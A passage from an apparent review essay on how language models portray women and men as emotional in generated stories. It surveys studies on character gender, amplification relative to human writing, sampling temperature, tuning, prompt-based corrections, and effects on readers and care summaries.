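Masoudian and colleagues counted gendered words across the whole story, and they acknowledge that this does not identify which character has the trait. Suppose a story is about a boy who cries all day while his mother and grandmother comfort him. Most of the gendered words could be female, so the story would count as evidence that the model links emotion with women, even though the emotional character is male. The results for "empathetic" have the same weakness, because an empathetic character needs someone to comfort, and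 the gendered words for that person are counted too.

The threshold also makes the scores harder to interpret. A GPT-4o story in which 70% of the gendered words are male counts as leaning female, because the model's plain stories average 72%. A high score therefore does not mean that most of the characters were women.

Stories may sometimes lack the requested trait. R1-70B's printed example for "neglectful" is about a girl who carefully picks flowers and gives them to a friend. In R1-32B's example for "bad ending", a broken ball is mended and the girl is happy again. When 58 people rated, from 1 to 5, how clearly stories expressed the requested attributes, the five models' averages ranged from 3.0 (neutral) to 3.9.

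Researchers could avoid most of these problems by asking for a story about one person who is very emotional, recording that person's sex, and then repeating the request with "calm", with "tall", and with no adjective. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and researchers have since used story tests to study other questions.

### Guessing who wrote a sentence

In an earlier experiment, described in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o sentences written in the style of a schoolchild, spelling mistakes included, and asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. They asked ten times per sentence and scored each answer 1 for a girl, 0 for a boy and 0.5 for a non-binary child.

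One pair of sentences described a sad child. When the child baked cookies with their mother to cheer up, the models nearly always imagined a girl, with averages of 1 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 0.9 for GPT-4o. When the child played catch with their father instead, the averages were 0.4 for GPT-3.5, 0.5 for GPT-4 and 0.7 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average across all the stereotypically masculine sentences was only 0.25, so sadness may have made it more likely to imagine a girl. But it also usually imagined a girl for a child who liked football or the colour blue, and no sentence described a child who played catch without being sad. The pair is therefore clearer evidence that the activity influenced the models than that sadness did.

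In another pair, all three models chose a girl every time a child reported that "The teacher said I should be more caring". This implies that the child isn't caring enough, so a model that only associated girls with being caring might have chosen a boy. The answers fit better with a belief that girls should be caring, which makes adults more likely to correct a girl who isn't. When the teacher wanted the child to be tougher instead, GPT-4o usually chose a boy (0.2), but GPT-3.5 still chose a girl every time.

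That last result is part of a wider asymmetry. The models almost always attributed feminine sentences to girls, but often attributed masculine ones to girls too. Fulgu and Capraro suggest that developers' further training promoted the inclusion of girls in traditionally male activities without doing the same for boys in traditionally female ones. A model that attributes sentences to girls this often will also attribute many emotional sentences to them, even if it does not associate emotion with girls in particular.

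### Animals are almost never female

In stories about animals, the imbalance runs strongly the other way. *Neutrality Bites* gave six models the start of a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen, and arrives there. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and nothing indicated its sex. The researchers classified 23,800 continuations by the pronouns used for the animal, and compared them with 1,327 continuations that people wrote for an earlier survey:

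| Writer | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

The models wrote 513 female animals and 9,673 male ones. More than half of the females were cats. Eight of the 3,400 bears were female. Mistral Medium wrote nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. Claude was the only model that wrote at least one female of every species. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test, made far more animals male than GPT-4o did.

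People had continued only the version set at a river, so the fairest comparison uses the models' river stories. In those, 31.6% of the animals were male and 2.8% were female, or about eleven males for every female, compared with about three in people's stories. The models left more animals without a sex than people did (65.6% compared with 46.7%) and did not make more of them male. Slightly more than half of the increase in animals without a sex came from a smaller share of females, although people had already made far fewer animals female than male.

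Melanie Walsh, the senior researcher, told the University of Washington (2026) that developers may be using neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. This would explain why so many animals are "it", but not why the animals given a sex are nearly always male. A model might produce both results if it was trained to avoid gender only when it detects a stereotype, and if it treats "he" as the default and "she" as a choice. The study examined only the models' outputs, so it cannot confirm either explanation.

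In StereoBias-Stories, about 64% of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories were male when the prompt asked for humans with one attribute, compared with 72% in plain stories. Male animals could account for much of this difference. If a quarter of the plain stories were about animals, and GPT-4o gave them the same ratio of males to females as in *Neutrality Bites*, the animals alone would raise the male share from 64% to about 72%. Nobody has published a count of the animals in those stories, so this only shows that the explanation is possible.

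### Stories about jobs have more women

Older models tended to write about men whatever the subject. In *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021), researchers had GPT-2 write stories from the titles of human-written ones. Among protagonists whose sex was clear, 36% were female in GPT-2's stories, compared with 42% in the human stories.

The balance had changed by the time of ChatGPT. For *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (2024), Spillner asked GPT-3.5 for stories about a day in the life of people in 66 occupations, half associated with women and half with men. The main character was a woman in 1,171 stories and a man in 609. Stories about occupations associated with women, such as hairdresser, had almost no male main characters. Doctors, lawyers and research scientists were also mostly women, which reverses the stereotype, while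 butchers and carpenters were mostly men.

*Experimental Narratives* (2023) found a smaller majority of women, 76 to 57, in 80 stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompts were based on the myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with a statue he carved, so they were more likely than most prompts to lead to a female character.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, repeated the occupation test with 106 occupations and ten newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Women were the main characters in roughly 65% to 80% of the stories, depending on the model. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only five. GPT-2 XL, an older model that was not trained to follow instructions and satisfy human raters, wrote about men 82% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this training produced the surplus of women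 in the newer models' stories. That is plausible, but GPT-4o also differs from GPT-2 XL in size and training text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that training.

The stories still followed job stereotypes despite the extra women. When Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most female to most male in each model's stories, the order matched people's beliefs about the jobs better than it matched the actual American workforce. A model can therefore write more women across occupations and still distribute them by stereotype. Similarly, it could write many more women and still make a larger share of them than of the men emotional.

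Not every study finds a large surplus of female characters. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a difference of only about 2% between the sexes across 25 occupations, though every model leaned towards women. In *Multilingual in Name Only?* (Adeeba, Khan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek 3.1 wrote 93 stories in Urdu with about 3.7 male protagonists for every female one. Many of the prompts used the titles of well-known stories, which the models often retold, so some of these men came from the original stories.

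The gender of GPT-4o's characters depends heavily on the subject of the story. It wrote mostly about women when Chen and colleagues asked for people with jobs, and mostly about males when Masoudian and colleagues asked for a toddler's story. It also created roughly 14 male animals for every female one. Even if it were equally likely to make male and female characters emotional, most of the emotional characters in its stories about people with jobs would be women, and nearly all of its emotional animals would be male.

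## Do models exaggerate the stereotype compared with human writers?

No published study has compared how much emotion women and men express in human and machine stories written from the same prompts, so nobody can say yet whether models exaggerate that part of the stereotype. The closest evidence is that GPT-3.5's heroines and heroes differed slightly more than those of human writers on related measures, such as how pleasant and powerful they seemed.

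### How to calculate amplification

For something people expect more of from women, such as emotion words, the formula is:

amplification = (women's average − men's average in the model's stories) − (women's average − men's average in human stories)

Suppose human writers use 12 emotion words per story for women and 10 for men, while a model uses 15 for women and 11 for men. The amplification is (15 − 11) − (12 − 10) = 2 words. Zero would mean that the two gaps are equal, and a negative result would mean that the model's gap is smaller. The model reverses the stereotype only if it uses fewer emotion words for women than for men. For anger, which people expect more of from men, each gap is the men's count minus the women's.

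If a scoring program wrongly adds two points to every woman, the error appears in both brackets of the formula and cancels out. But the result also depends on how emotional the model's writing is overall. A model that doubled everyone's emotion words would give women 24 and men 20, so the gap would grow from 2 words to 4, even though women still had 1.2 times as many as men. The ratio is therefore worth reporting too.

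### Human and machine stories from the same prompts

Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, collected 272,600 human stories written for about 97,000 prompts on a Reddit forum where people post story ideas for others to write. They then had GPT-3.5 write 206,226 more stories for the same prompts. They told the model that it was writing for Reddit and wanted upvotes.

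Software treated the most frequently mentioned character as the protagonist and used pronouns to determine the character's gender. A second program, COMET, inferred traits that the text only implied. The researchers scored those traits on six scales, including valence (how pleasant), arousal (how active) and dominance (how much in control). They standardised the scores so that one unit equals one standard deviation across all the stories.

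Huang and colleagues concluded that human and machine stories have similar gender biases. Their averages also allow the amplification to be calculated, here as the amount by which GPT-3.5's gap exceeds the human one:

| Scale | Women minus men, human stories | Women minus men, GPT-3.5 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | +0.05 | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Arousal | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Dominance | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
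| Power | −0.07 | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Appearance | +0.14 | +0.20 | 0.06 |
| Intellect | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.03 |

GPT-3.5 had the wider gap on all six scales. Rounding could explain this for dominance, but not for valence or power, where its gap was roughly twice the human writers'. The differences are still tiny. If valence scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen heroine would seem more pleasant than a randomly chosen hero about 51% of the time in the human stories and 55% in GPT-3.5's. Whether a human or GPT-3.5 wrote the story mattered far more than the character's gender, since even GPT-3.5's heroes (0.34) scored well above the human writers' heroines (−0.38).

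Some of the amplification may come from the prompts. When a prompt was about a woman, GPT-3.5 usually kept her as the protagonist, while human writers changed the protagonist's gender more often. GPT-3.5's stories about women therefore came from a different mix of prompts than human writers' stories about women. If prompts about women tended to suggest gentler plots, GPT-3.5's heroines would seem more pleasant even if the model wrote about women and men the same way. Comparing heroines and heroes within each prompt would remove this problem.

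None of the six scales measures how much emotion a character shows. A joyful heroine and a serene one can both have high valence, and a hero can have high arousal because he is running. Heroines who are more pleasant, less active and less in control than heroes fit the idea of a gentle woman better than the idea of a tearful one.

### GPT-3 and published novels

In an older study, *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) used novels as the human reference. They took single sentences about 2,154 main characters from 402 contemporary books, had GPT-3 continue each sentence five times, and compared the continuations with what came next in the book. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to measure how much of each text concerned each topic.

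Women's stories contained more about family, emotions and body parts, and men's more about politics, war, sports and crime. GPT-3's gender differences closely followed those in the books, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation measures how similar the patterns are, not whether the differences are the same size. It would be a perfect 1 even if every difference in GPT-3's stories were twice as large as in the books.

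Lucy and Bamman also separated the effect of gender from that of the opening sentence. When an opening did not reveal the character's gender, GPT-3 sometimes continued it with a woman in one story and a man in another. The researchers paired 7,334 such stories. One topic, which included the words "feel", "want" and "life", took up 1.8 percentage points more of stories about women than of stories about men overall, but only 1.0 point more in the paired stories. Nearly half of the original gap may therefore have come from the openings. Gender still had an effect, but the topic was measured across the whole story, so it does not show which character had the feelings.

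### Newer comparisons

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are now mainly of historical interest, and newer comparisons with human writers have examined other questions. Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, collected 200 recent human-written stories from Reddit and had a model write a prompt to fit each one. Eight models, including GPT-4o mini, then wrote 4,400 stories from those prompts. The researchers classified the protagonists in eight ways, including whether the story makes their thoughts, emotions and motives clear, but did not compare women with men.

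Brei and colleagues released their data, so anyone could add that comparison, but 200 human stories are too few to detect a subtle difference. With 100 heroines and 100 heroes, chance would typically shift the gap between them by about 0.14 standard deviations. The human gaps in the GPT-3.5 study were between 0.04 and 0.14.

Two other studies compare models with people on how often they make characters female, but not on how emotional those characters are. In *Neutrality Bites*, models made animals female much less often than people did, while in *Experimental Narratives*, GPT-4 wrote more female characters than people did. *Inclusivity in Large Language Models* (2024) looks at writers rather than characters. It found that when models rewrote scientific abstracts, they widened the gap between male and female authors on some measures of emotional language.

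### What the training text contributes

A model that reproduced the word patterns of its training text in exactly the same proportions would repeat the stereotype without amplifying it. Its writing could still seem exaggerated when compared with writing that is less stereotyped than the training text.

*SPAGBias* (2026), a study of which places models associate with men and women, counted how often words for places and words for men occur together in C4, a large collection of web pages. Counting how often "she" and "wept" occur together would show how much of a model's gap between women and men was already in the text.

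Human writing may itself exaggerate reality. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) studies age because, unlike emotion, it can be measured objectively. According to the US census, working women and men do not differ systematically in age, yet online media portray women as younger. Nature Asia reports that when ChatGPT generated around 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, it made women 1.6 years younger than men on average.

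This shows that a model can reproduce a difference that barely exists outside the media. But the 1.6-year difference is relative to the census, not to human writing. To show that ChatGPT amplifies what people write, researchers would need to compare its résumés with résumés people wrote for the same jobs.

### What choosing the likeliest answer contributes

A model can amplify a difference even if it has learned the human pattern exactly. Suppose 55 of 100 writers would describe a woman as sad after a quarrel and 45 would describe her as angry, while 45 would describe a man as sad and 55 as angry. A model that has learned these proportions but always gives the most likely answer will describe every woman as sad and every man as angry. The gap in sadness is 10 percentage points among the human writers and 100 in the model's answers, an amplification of 90 points.

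Most models have a setting called temperature that controls how strongly they favour likely words. With two possible answers, the calculation is:

chance of "sad" = *p*^(1/*T*) ÷ (*p*^(1/*T*) + *q*^(1/*T*))

Here *p* and *q* are the learned probabilities of "sad" and "angry", and *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared, so the woman's chance of being sad becomes 0.3025 ÷ (0.3025 + 0.2025), or about 60%. In the example, temperature has this effect:

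| Temperature | Women made sad | Men made sad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 0.7 | 57% | 43% | 14 points |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 0 (always the likeliest) | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used a temperature of 0 in their one-word emotion test. Their results therefore show how often the most likely answer changed with gender, but not how much the probabilities differed. Llama2-70b's fivefold gap in anger, for example, could come from a much smaller difference in probability.

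Always choosing the most likely answer can also hide a difference. If 90 of 100 writers would make the woman sad and 60 would make the man sad, the model would write "sad" for both, and the 30-point gap found in human writing would disappear.

The story experiments used higher temperatures, so this mechanism probably affected them less. Lucy and Bamman used 0.9 and Huang and colleagues 0.95, which would widen the gap in the example by only about a point. Masoudian and colleagues used 0.7 with a search that keeps the two most promising continuations at each step, which also favours likely text. Xu and Wang kept the downloadable models' recommended settings. In *Neutrality Bites*, changing the temperature made little difference to the animals' genders, so the shortage of females there needs another explanation.

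A story involves hundreds of such choices, and early ones affect later ones. Once a model has written that a woman's eyes filled, tears become more likely in the next sentence. Some settings also exclude unlikely words. Brei and colleagues let their downloadable models choose only from the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability. If a man weeps in only 5% of the continuations a model has learned, a limit like this could prevent the model from ever writing that he weeps.

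### What later training contributes

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on examples of good answers. Many then train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

Training on human preferences could strengthen or weaken the stereotype. If raters slightly prefer stories in which the heroine cries and the hero stays calm, the training will make such stories more common, even if nobody mentions gender. If the developers' guidelines tell raters to mark down stereotypes, the training will make such stories rarer. *SPAGBias* shows how to test for such a preference. It gave two reward models the same prompt about a place, with either a man or a woman as the answer, and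 recorded which answer scored higher. Researchers could do the same with two copies of a story that differ only in whether a man or a woman cries.

Training on preferences can also make a model's answers more alike, much as lowering the temperature does. GPT-3.5's stories varied less than the human ones, even though the temperature was close to 1. The standard deviation for valence was about 0.7 for GPT-3.5 and about 1.0 for human writers. But the human stories came from many people, so they might vary more than stories by any single author, whether a person or a model.

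### Whether reversals come from overcorrection

A model trained to avoid stereotypes may learn to do the opposite of what the stereotype predicts. Xu and Wang suggest this when they write that Gemini 2.0 Flash "may overfit to avoiding gender stereotypes", though they were explaining why its men were warmer, not why they had more emotion words. Chen and colleagues also mention overcorrection as a possible reason for the surplus of women in stories about jobs.

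One argument for overcorrection is that the reversals appear where developers have most reason to look for bias. Stereotypes about jobs are well known, and Gemini portrayed men as warmest relative to women in stories about work and business. *Neutrality Bites* chose talking animals partly because developers were unlikely to have trained models on that subject, and the models strongly favoured males in that setting. Stanford (2025) reports that the age study's researchers criticised companies for relying too much on simplistic filtering, which might catch a familiar stereotype but miss one about age.

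Other results from Gemini make it less likely that the model follows a firm rule about gender. It gave men 4.6 more emotion words than women when the prompt included a picture of the characters and 4.1 more when there was no picture, but only 1.5 more when the picture was blank. The number of extra sentences it gave men also fell by about half with a blank picture. A blank picture contains no information about gender, so a rule against stereotypes should work equally well with one. The reversal seems to depend at least partly on something else, such as how the model handles images.

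### Comparing a model before and after tuning

The most direct test of overcorrection is to compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with the same model after further training (tuning). If tuning caused a reversal, the base model should portray women as more emotional and the tuned model should portray men as more emotional. If both portray men as more emotional, something other than tuning must be the cause.

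No published comparison of this kind measures emotion in stories, but several cover related subjects:

- In *SPAGBias*, the base version of Llama 3 (8B) strongly associated every place with men, while the tuned version associated some places with women. Neither was close to neutral.
- *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) found much less gender bias in job recommendations from tuned Llama models than from base ones. The base models produced only about a tenth as many recommendations, however, and small samples can make two groups look more different than they are.
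- *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that tuning generally raised the level of expertise in models' answers but left the order of demographic groups largely unchanged.

Tuning can evidently shift a model towards women, which it would have to do to cause overcorrection. But the third result suggests that tuning can also change the overall level of a trait while preserving the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues' models showed a similar pattern. They produced many women overall, but the order of jobs by share of women still followed the stereotype. If emotion works the same way, a tuned model might make everyone more expressive and still make women more expressive than men.

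A good test also has to separate the effect of tuning from that of prompt format, since people give base models text to continue but chat with tuned models. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), a study of how models imitate people with several demographic characteristics, did this with Llama 3.1 (8B). It tested the base model with a plain text prompt, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model in its chat format. The first two conditions differ only in tuning, and the last two only in format. The design cannot separate training on example answers from training on preferences, because the public tuned model has had both.

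To test emotion, researchers could give both versions of a model an opening such as "Anna had a serious argument with a friend. She felt" and record the probabilities of "sad" and "angry" as the next word, then repeat the test with Tom. Using the probabilities directly would avoid any distortion from temperature. Asking a few hundred people to complete the same sentences would also show whether either version exaggerates the difference people make between Anna and Tom. The test is possible for any model whose developer releases both versions, but only Google could run it on Gemini 2.0 Flash, because the base version is not public.

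## Can the difference be reduced, and should it be?

Researchers have narrowed the emotion-word gap in some models by changing the prompt, but the same changes had little effect on others and may have widened the gap in one or two. Whether a narrower gap is an improvement depends on what the text is for and on whether the gap narrowed because the model used more emotion words for men or fewer for women.

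### Two corrections tried in GENRES

Xu and Wang tried two ways of making the stories in GENRES fairer. In the first, they gave each model a general instruction to let both characters make decisions and feel varied emotions, and to avoid making one "consistently more emotive or stoic".

In the second, another language model acted as a critic. It checked each draft against four questions, including whether both characters had varied emotions and whether they received similar attention. If it found an imbalance, it suggested small edits and the original model revised the story, for up to three rounds. The corrections had these effects on the gap (men's emotion words minus women's):

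| Model | No correction | Instruction | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −3.17 | −1.45 | −2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −3.01 | −3.76 | −4.04 |
| GPT-4o | −1.55 | −1.49 | −1.85 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | −0.45 | −0.69 | −0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +4.57 | +1.20 | +1.67 |

Chance alone would typically make two sets of 1,440 stories differ by about three-quarters of a word. Gemini's improvement is therefore almost certainly real, and the smaller Qwen model's improvement with the instruction probably is too. GPT-4o barely changed. The larger Qwen model's gap grew by 0.7 words with the instruction and 1.0 with the critic. Those increases could be due to chance, but there is no sign that either correction helped. Phi-4's gap also grew with the critic, from −3.03 to −4.05.

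Even Gemini's improvement may have little to do with emotion. Men in Gemini's stories originally had 0.97 more sentences per story than women, and the instruction cut this difference to 0.38. If the difference in length explained the whole original gap, each extra sentence would account for 4.7 emotion words, and the cut would explain 2.8 of the 3.4 words by which the gap fell. The instruction may mainly have given women a larger part in the story. A blank picture, with no instruction about fairness, narrowed Gemini's gap almost as much.

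In the larger Qwen model's stories, men's lead in sentences grew from 0.09 to about 0.25 with either correction, but women's lead in emotion words did not shrink.

### Why general instructions can miss the gap

A critic that reads one story at a time cannot detect a pattern that exists only across many stories. Even when the woman has three more emotion words on average, the man has more in many of the stories. A story where the woman has more is not unfair in itself, since she may be the one who has received bad news. The critic has no more reason to object to it than to one where the man has more.

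The instruction and the critic's questions were also about the range of emotions rather than the amount. If a man is briefly annoyed and then relieved, while a woman spends a paragraph on each of those feelings, both have varied emotions.

More specific wording might work better. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compared three story prompts: one that did not mention fairness, one that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters, and one that forbade stereotypical depictions. Only the ban tended to reduce stereotyped associations, such as the one between women and administrative jobs. The study did not measure how emotional the characters were, so a ban on giving women more emotional language would have to be tested separately.

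Older evidence on such instructions is less discouraging for gender alone than for gender and race combined. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) told three models to avoid bias in biographies, professor reviews and reference letters, then measured how far the texts differed in portraying people as assertive or as caring. They concluded that the instruction frequently made bias worse, and their overall score, which combines gender and race, did rise in five of the nine combinations of model and type of text. But the score for gender alone fell in seven, and rose only in Mistral's reviews and letters.

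Another approach is to correct many stories together. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a way of training models so that their answers, taken together, match a chosen mix. In stories about a day in the life of someone with a given job, the method controlled characters' gender no better than existing methods. For sentiment, it came closer to the intended mix than those methods, on average across four models. The sentiment result is encouraging, but setting the mood of a whole story is easier than dividing emotion between two characters.

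Researchers could also try to reduce the difference without training the model. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* had models write 24 stories at a time, counted the characters by gender and ethnicity, and asked the models to explain any imbalance. Researchers could similarly count the emotion words used for female and male characters. The model's explanation might be wrong, but the count would show any imbalance across the stories that isn't visible in a single one.

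Researchers have also tried altering the numbers a model computes while processing text. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a small change towards wording associated with women made answers more hesitant, while a large one ruined the text. Muthukumarana and colleagues could tell from a small Llama model's internal numbers whether a bedtime story was for a daughter or a son. But swapping that information between prompts changed the wording no more than random alterations did, so finding where a model represents gender is evidently not enough to control how it writes.

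### What a model should aim for

The simplest target is for models to portray women and men as equally emotional. Muthukumarana and colleagues propose that when a prompt does not mention a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow what the stories offer. By the same reasoning, if a prompt includes only the fact that two colleagues have missed a deadline, naming one of them Anna rather than Tom is no reason to make that character more upset. This standard is easy to test and requires no theory of how the sexes differ.

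Equality still leaves open how much emotion characters should show, because a model could close a gap of three words by giving men three more or women three fewer. Xu and Wang observe that emotional language can enrich a character, though they worry that giving women more of it reinforces conventional roles. If it does enrich characters, the stereotype also deprives male characters of that richness. A father who shows nothing at his daughter's wedding may be an interesting character once, but a model that writes most fathers this way is leaving something out. Taking emotion away from the bride to match him would make the story worse.

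More emotion words do not guarantee a deeper character. GPT-4o's female characters had more of them than its male characters but were slightly less rounded. Attributing more emotions to people is not always better either. Herbert and colleagues fine-tuned a model to recognise emotions equally in both sexes, and it did so by assigning nearly every emotion to everyone.

*Neutrality Bites* raises a related objection. The models that avoided gender wrote almost no female animals, even though avoiding gender looks even-handed. A model that made every character calm to avoid stereotypes would likewise treat both sexes the same, but its stories would lose much of what makes fiction worth reading.

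Some would prefer a model to match measured behaviour. Women do smile and cry more than men on average, and a model that researchers use to predict how people will react should reflect that. Readers also expect characters to behave like people they know. But averages are a poor guide to individuals, since women and men overlap a great deal even in how much they smile. Display rules probably produce part of the difference, so stories that copy it could help keep those rules in force. Accuracy and harm are separate matters, and Le Jeune and colleagues asked about each when they had 247 people judge whether associations between characters' traits reinforced a harmful stereotype and whether they were common in real-world data.

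A third possibility is for the model to follow the user's request and the conventions of the genre. A novelist who asks for a weeping heroine in a Victorian melodrama has made an artistic choice, and a model that makes the heroine calmer is less useful. But most requests leave such choices open. As Muthukumarana and colleagues point out, someone who asks for a bedtime story for a daughter has not said whether she likes astronomy or looking after animals. Genre conventions contain the stereotype too, as Wattpad's frightened heroines show, so relying on them to fill the gap is not neutral. Following the request therefore justifies a stereotype only when the user asked for it.

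*Neutrality Bites* recommends a fourth target, spreading possibilities more equally across characters. For emotion, this would mean that a large set of stories included stoic women and tearful men as well as the reverse, but no single story would have to be balanced. This suits fiction well because one character can still break down while the other copes.

The main objection is that people read stories one at a time. Suppose a model writes about one frightened child per story and makes that child a girl half the time. Among children who hear five of these stories, about one in 32 would still hear only about frightened girls. An app could keep track of which stories each child had already heard, but a model that starts every conversation afresh cannot. Someone also has to decide whether the mix should be equal or match measured behaviour.

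In open-ended fiction, it seems best for models to follow the request where it is specific, and otherwise to vary characters' emotions without favouring either sex. Where models currently give female characters more emotion, that should usually mean giving male characters more. When the purpose is to predict what real people will do, measured behaviour is a better guide.

### Effects on readers

The case for correcting stereotyped stories is stronger if they change what people believe. Experiments show that they can, at least briefly, but mostly for stereotypes about school subjects, toys and jobs.

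In *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children’s implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), 336 children aged 6 to 11 each heard two short stories. In one version, the boys loved maths and the girls loved reading, and in another the roles were swapped. A third version was about swimming and tennis. The children then sorted pictures of boys and girls and words about maths and reading as fast as they could. Sorting faster when "boy" and "maths" shared a button indicates that a child automatically associates the two.

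Children who heard the stereotyped stories showed a stronger association than those who heard the swapped ones or those who heard about sport. The comparison with the sport group is weaker evidence, because the researchers recruited that group later instead of assigning children to it at random. The stories had no significant effect on how closely children associated maths with themselves.

Among studies of children, the one most closely related to emotion examined how television characters react to one another. Lamer, Dvorak and colleagues (2022) found that characters in 12 popular American children's programmes showed slightly more favourable nonverbal behaviour towards characters who fitted gender stereotypes. Girls felt more pressure to be feminine after watching clips with this pattern than after clips that reversed it, but only if they were good at reading emotions, and a second experiment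 gave the same result. Subtle cues can therefore affect some children, but these clips varied how others treated a character, not how emotional she was.

Stories and pictures can also weaken stereotypes. *Do storybooks really break children's gender stereotypes?*, a 2013 review, describes a study in which children aged two to five played more with toys associated with the other sex after hearing about a child who played with such toys. In *Peer Toy Play as a Gateway to Children’s Gender Flexibility*, children who saw magazine pictures of other children playing with such toys became more likely to say that toys were for both boys and girls. The 2013 review found mixed results overall, and boys often changed less than girls.

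The best evidence that biased AI output can change adults' judgements comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Glickman and Sharot trained a program on the answers of people who had judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The program exaggerated this slight bias, answering "sad" 65% of the time.

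A new group then did the task, giving each answer before seeing the program's, so they could not simply copy it. They chose "sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the program and 56.3% of the time while working with it, rising to 61.4% in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

That experiment shows that a program can change how people read emotion, but it does not show that a program can teach people a gender stereotype, because it did not compare men's and women's faces. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, participants saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. Afterwards, they chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. A group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. Glickman and Sharot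 do not know how long these effects last.

Biased output can also affect what people write. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), students wrote essays recommending a career for a person described in a short biography. With a biased AI assistant, 71.4% of essays recommended a job that fitted the person's gender stereotype, compared with 39.0% with a neutral assistant and 45.0% in a control group.

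People do not accept every stereotype they read. Participants in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) agreed more with unbiased statements about gender than with biased AI-generated ones, even when they did not know the source. But a few extra emotion words are harder to notice than an openly biased statement, so they may be harder to resist. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people underestimated how much a biased program had influenced them.

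None of these studies gave people stories in which women were more emotional than men and then measured their belief in the stereotype. Related evidence makes it reasonable to infer that such stories strengthen the stereotype, but the size of any effect is unknown.

### When a program judges real people's feelings

Mistakes about emotion matter more directly when a model describes a patient or client. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made male and female versions of notes on 617 older people in London and had four models summarise them. BART, a model from 2019, used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men, but "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women.

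Gemma, a model from 2024, tended to play down women's health problems in its summaries. In one pair of summaries, it listed a man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but described the same conditions in a woman as "health complications". Llama 3 showed no significant differences, so a care service could avoid much of the problem by choosing its model carefully. Rickman infers that summaries like Gemma's could lead to women receiving less care, but did not measure any care decisions.

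Models' errors in mental health do not always follow the stereotype. *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* gave ChatGPT-4 descriptions of people with eating disorders that were identical except for gender and sexual orientation. The model rated the men's mental quality of life lower than the women's. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, models' odds of diagnosing depression were half as high for women as for men, whereas earlier research suggests that clinicians overdiagnose it in women. The models could give only one diagnosis per case, which may have distorted this result. Still, a correction based on the assumption that models always overestimate women's sadness could make such errors worse.

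A support chatbot could also respond to the wrong emotion. If it mistook women's anger for sadness, as Llama2-13b did, it might console a woman who wanted help confronting her boss. No study has yet measured this harm, but developers can test for the error by comparing a tool's answers with what people say they feel. A tool that assigns each emotion equally often to women and men could still be wrong about one sex more often than the other.
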